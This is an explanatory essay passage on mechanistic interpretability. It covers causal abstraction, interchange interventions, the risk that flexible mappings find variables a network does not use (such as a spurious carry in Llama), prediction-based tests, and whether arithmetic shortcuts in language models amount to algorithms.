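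In one sense, a network that uses shortcuts always has an algorithm to describe. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that, without further interpretation, a trained network's algorithm is its forward pass, the whole series of calculations from input to output. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that any circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. A list of billions of multiplications is exact but explains almost nothing. The more useful question is whether a much shorter description also gets the intermediate results right.

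### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. The basic condition for one model to be an abstraction of another is

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the low-level system, such as a network, and H is the high-level algorithm. L_i is the network after an intervention *i*, and Run gives the values of all the variables once the model has finished. The map ω takes *i* to the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's.

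Suppose we change the network, run it and translate the outcome into the algorithm's terms. If the algorithm describes the network, making the matching change in the algorithm and running it gives the same values for every intervention under consideration. Activation patching is one way to make such changes in a network.

### Forcing one state in the lamp example

On the input 1 0 1 1, the lamp's states are 1 1 0 1. Suppose researchers force the second state to 0 and leave the input unchanged.

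A network that toggles its state step by step starts the third step from the forced 0. The third symbol flips the state to 1 and the fourth flips it back to 0, so the last two outputs become 1 0 instead of 0 1. A one-layer network that counts the ones afresh at each position does not use the second state. It still counts two ones at the third position and three at the fourth, so its last two outputs stay 0 1.

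A network could also merge neighbouring moves in pairs, as many of Li and colleagues' networks did with rearrangements. After the first round of merging, position 2 already holds its final state. Position 4 uses that state in the second round but position 3 doesn't, so setting position 2's value to 0 between the rounds changes the fourth output but not the third.

| Procedure | Normal outputs | Outputs with the second state forced to 0 |
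|---|---|---|
| Toggling step by step | 1 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 0 |
| Counting afresh at each position | 1 1 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 |
| Merging in pairs | 1 1 0 1 | 1 0 0 0 |

All three procedures give the right answer on every input, so testing their answers can't distinguish them, but this intervention does. If H is toggling and L is the counting network, the left side of the formula gives 1 0 0 1 and the right side gives 1 0 1 0, so the condition fails.

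Real experiments are harder because nobody knows in advance where a network stores the second state. If researchers overwrite a copy that later layers never use, the later outputs stay the same even in a network that toggles. A predicted change in the later outputs is therefore better evidence for toggling than no change is against it.

Networks also tend to spread one quantity over many units. Geiger and colleagues therefore let researchers first re-describe the network with new variables, provided the re-description is reversible. They discuss a network that takes two pairs of items and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. Psychologists had proposed that a solver checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results. In an earlier experiment, researchers couldn't find these checks in any set of the network's units, but found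 them after rotating the space of its internal vectors.

Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically. It adjusts the rotation until copying one part of the rotated vector from one input to another changes the output as the algorithm predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of copies that have the predicted effect.

### When the mapping does the work

The freedom to re-describe a network creates a serious problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may use any reversible mapping, however complicated, then a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. The proof makes five assumptions:

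1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different vectors in every layer.
3. For every possible output, each layer has some vector that leads to it.
4. The order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the network's computations.
5. The network solves the task.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Suppose a network with several layers counts, and we want to show that it toggles. Its vectors still contain the whole input, so a complicated enough mapping can recover 1 0 1 1 from them. Roughly speaking, the mapping can then compute what toggling would give after the forced 0, and produce vectors that make the network output 1 0. The intervention has the predicted effect even though the network counts, because the mapping computed the result of toggling.

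The fourth assumption still seems to rule out some claims. A 12-layer network has too few layers to match the order of a thousand toggles under any mapping, so the theorem doesn't support the claim that a shallow network simulates a long process one step at a time.

The problem is even worse in practice than the theorem suggests. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible mappings on Pythia language models, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model must name the recipient. The mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on untrained models with random weights, which can't do the task. But a mapping that exists in theory can be hard to find. On the task with two pairs of items, both linear and flexible mappings failed to align the network with an algorithm that first stores a copy of one item, and their accuracy stayed at about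 50%.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem decades ago when they argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. An obvious response is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. In the Pythia models, linear mappings followed the model's own accuracy during training much more closely than flexible ones did. But researchers have found small recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear form, so allowing only simple mappings could miss a procedure that a network really uses.

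### A carry that the network does not need

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that even linear mappings can find variables that a network doesn't use. This can happen when the network's vector space has two unrelated directions, where the first separates inputs by some property and moving along the second changes the output. A linear mapping can link them, so that a difference in the property produces a change along the second direction.

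The researchers first looked for a variable that makes the subject's gender decide whether the verb is singular or plural, which no competent model of English should have. With this variable, "the man" would take "is" and "the woman" would take "are". They trained a mapping on Pythia-1B and found such a variable. On new sentences, changing it strongly shifted the model's predictions between singular and plural verbs.

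The second example is a variable that other researchers had seriously proposed, unlike the first, which nobody would believe in. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, and it might do so by computing whether to carry a one. 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so copying the carry variable from the second sum to the first should turn 91 into 81. Rotations alone could not find this variable, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping did, and interventions using that mapping usually worked.

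The researchers then removed the two dimensions the mapping had used. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them. They acknowledge that other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a missing one. But they found that the same kind of mapping could make the supposed carry change the answer by amounts other than ten, which is strong evidence that the mapping had created the connection between the carry and the answer.

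This shows that successful interventions through a learned mapping aren't enough to establish that a network has a carry variable, though Llama may still have one somewhere. Researchers should also remove the variable and check whether the same method can produce effects that make no sense.

### Prediction as a test

Geiger and colleagues accept that their definition is very permissive, but reply that a system can implement an algorithm in this minimal sense without the algorithm explaining much about it. They say a good explanation should predict what the system will do on new inputs or after further training. For example, if a child who can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces is using the general algorithm, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. Failing with arrows would mean that the first test measured a narrower skill.

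Sutter and colleagues found some evidence for this reply. Their flexible mappings no longer worked well when the training and test sentences used different names. The mappings had apparently learned about particular names rather than a general procedure in the network.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests the idea more directly. In one of its five tasks, the model must judge whether an item's price lies between two others. The researchers located the relevant variables with ordinary prompts, then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign.

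To predict whether the model would answer a new prompt correctly, they copied the located variable from that prompt into prompts the model had answered correctly. If the copied value consistently produced the same answer the model gave to the new prompt, they predicted that this answer was right. On inputs unlike the original ones, this method beat earlier methods by an average of 13.84% on AUC-ROC, which measures how well a method ranks right answers above wrong ones.

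So variables found this way can capture something that a network reuses in new situations. However, Huang and colleagues started from high-level models that earlier work had already verified, so their results don't show how often prediction would expose a false model. The false carry in Llama passed a test on new sums, but these were ordinary two-digit sums like those used to train the mapping, so the result doesn't refute Geiger and colleagues' reply. It shows only that testing on held-out data isn't a strong enough test.

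Predictions can also help researchers choose between procedures. For example, Liu and colleagues' transformers failed on rare counts, which fits counting but not toggling. But predictions about answers cannot distinguish toggling from exact counting, because both always give the right answer. Distinguishing them requires predictions about interventions or about what the network will learn next.

### Is there an algorithm behind a shortcut?

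In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) think that the four language models they studied do arithmetic without a general algorithm. In Llama 3 8B, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and makes those results more likely. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. On 226 − 68, the small effects of many such neurons add up to favour 158. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

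About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to explain most of the model's arithmetic, and 91% of them fitted a pattern the researchers had defined. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose patterns matched a problem cut accuracy to nearly zero. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons lowered accuracy much less.

The best argument for the "no algorithm" view is that these pushes form an unordered collection. Nikankin and colleagues found no series of steps like the columns and carries of written addition, and the models still failed on some problems that a real algorithm would solve. But the models read each number as a single token, which makes it harder to work digit by digit. The researchers say that models with one token per digit might give different results, and that their list of patterns reflects what people find easy to recognise.

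Checking which patterns match, adding up their contributions to each possible answer, and choosing the answer with the highest total is also a definite procedure. These results are therefore strong evidence that the models don't use the textbook algorithm, but much weaker evidence that they use no algorithm at all.

Geiger and colleagues' definition leads to the view that a shortcut is itself an algorithm. Suppose a network compares two pairs of items correctly, except that it treats one particular mismatched pair as a match. Strictly speaking, it implements a variant of the algorithm that includes this exception. The carry-free method is likewise a correct algorithm for adding columns and dropping the carries, and for ordinary addition when no carry is needed.

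This view is attractive because it makes errors predictable, down to the exact digits in the case of Brown and VanLehn's pupils. We could not make such specific predictions if we assumed that the errors came from having no method.

A variant with one exception is informative, but exceptions can accumulate, and a variant with ten thousand is little more than a record of the network's behaviour. The more accurate description also isn't always the better explanation. The variant treats the mismatched pair exactly as the network does, so judged against the variant, the network hasn't made a mistake. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may sometimes explain more, for example if a larger system treats the answer as an error and corrects it.

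A third view is that the answer depends on the inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The early layers kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 the network had added them all. In the layers between, no single informative description, such as "the first two numbers have been added", fitted every input, so the researchers assigned different descriptions to different inputs.

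They did the same for a logic task with 64 possible inputs. When every intervention had to work as predicted, a single description covered at most about half of the inputs, while one combination of two descriptions covered 75% and another covered 88%. Combining descriptions also suits BERT's uneven scores on HANS, since one rule can hardly describe a network that uses the same core of attention heads to handle swaps well and "if" sentences badly.

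Claims about a network's algorithm should therefore state which inputs they cover. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines causal abstraction so that the condition must hold only for pairs of inputs in a chosen dataset. But Pîslar and colleagues sorted the inputs by which interventions had worked on them. That doesn't provide a rule for deciding which description fits a new input, and finer divisions could keep improving the fit while explaining less. In the addition task, the descriptions also differ mainly in how much of the sum the network has computed by a given layer, which is a smaller difference than switching between a heuristic and a reliable method.

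*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that symbolic systems such as logic and grammar may describe the problem that a mind or network solves (Marr's computational level) rather than the mechanism that solves it.

Their argument is mainly about the human mind. Researchers have long taken people's ability to combine familiar ideas in new ways as evidence that the mind works with explicit symbols and rules. Neural networks now have much the same ability without any built-in rules, so behaviour alone is poor evidence about the mechanism. The networks learned from language, code and mathematics, which follow rules. A network that approximates those rules closely will appear to follow them, whatever happens inside it.

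On this view, "it adds with carries" could describe what a network approximates even if the network never computes a carry, and shortcuts would show up where the approximation fails. But this argument is about what behaviour can prove, so it doesn't settle what any particular network computes. Griffiths and colleagues leave open the possibility that some networks implement symbolic systems and call for more research on the mechanisms.

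In at least one case, the symbolic account seems to describe part of the mechanism too. When Satariyan and colleagues copied a vector from one multiplication into another with a different carry, the answer digit usually changed as long multiplication predicts. Unlike Llama's false carry, this result can't have come from a trained mapping, because they copied whole vectors from real inputs and didn't train one.
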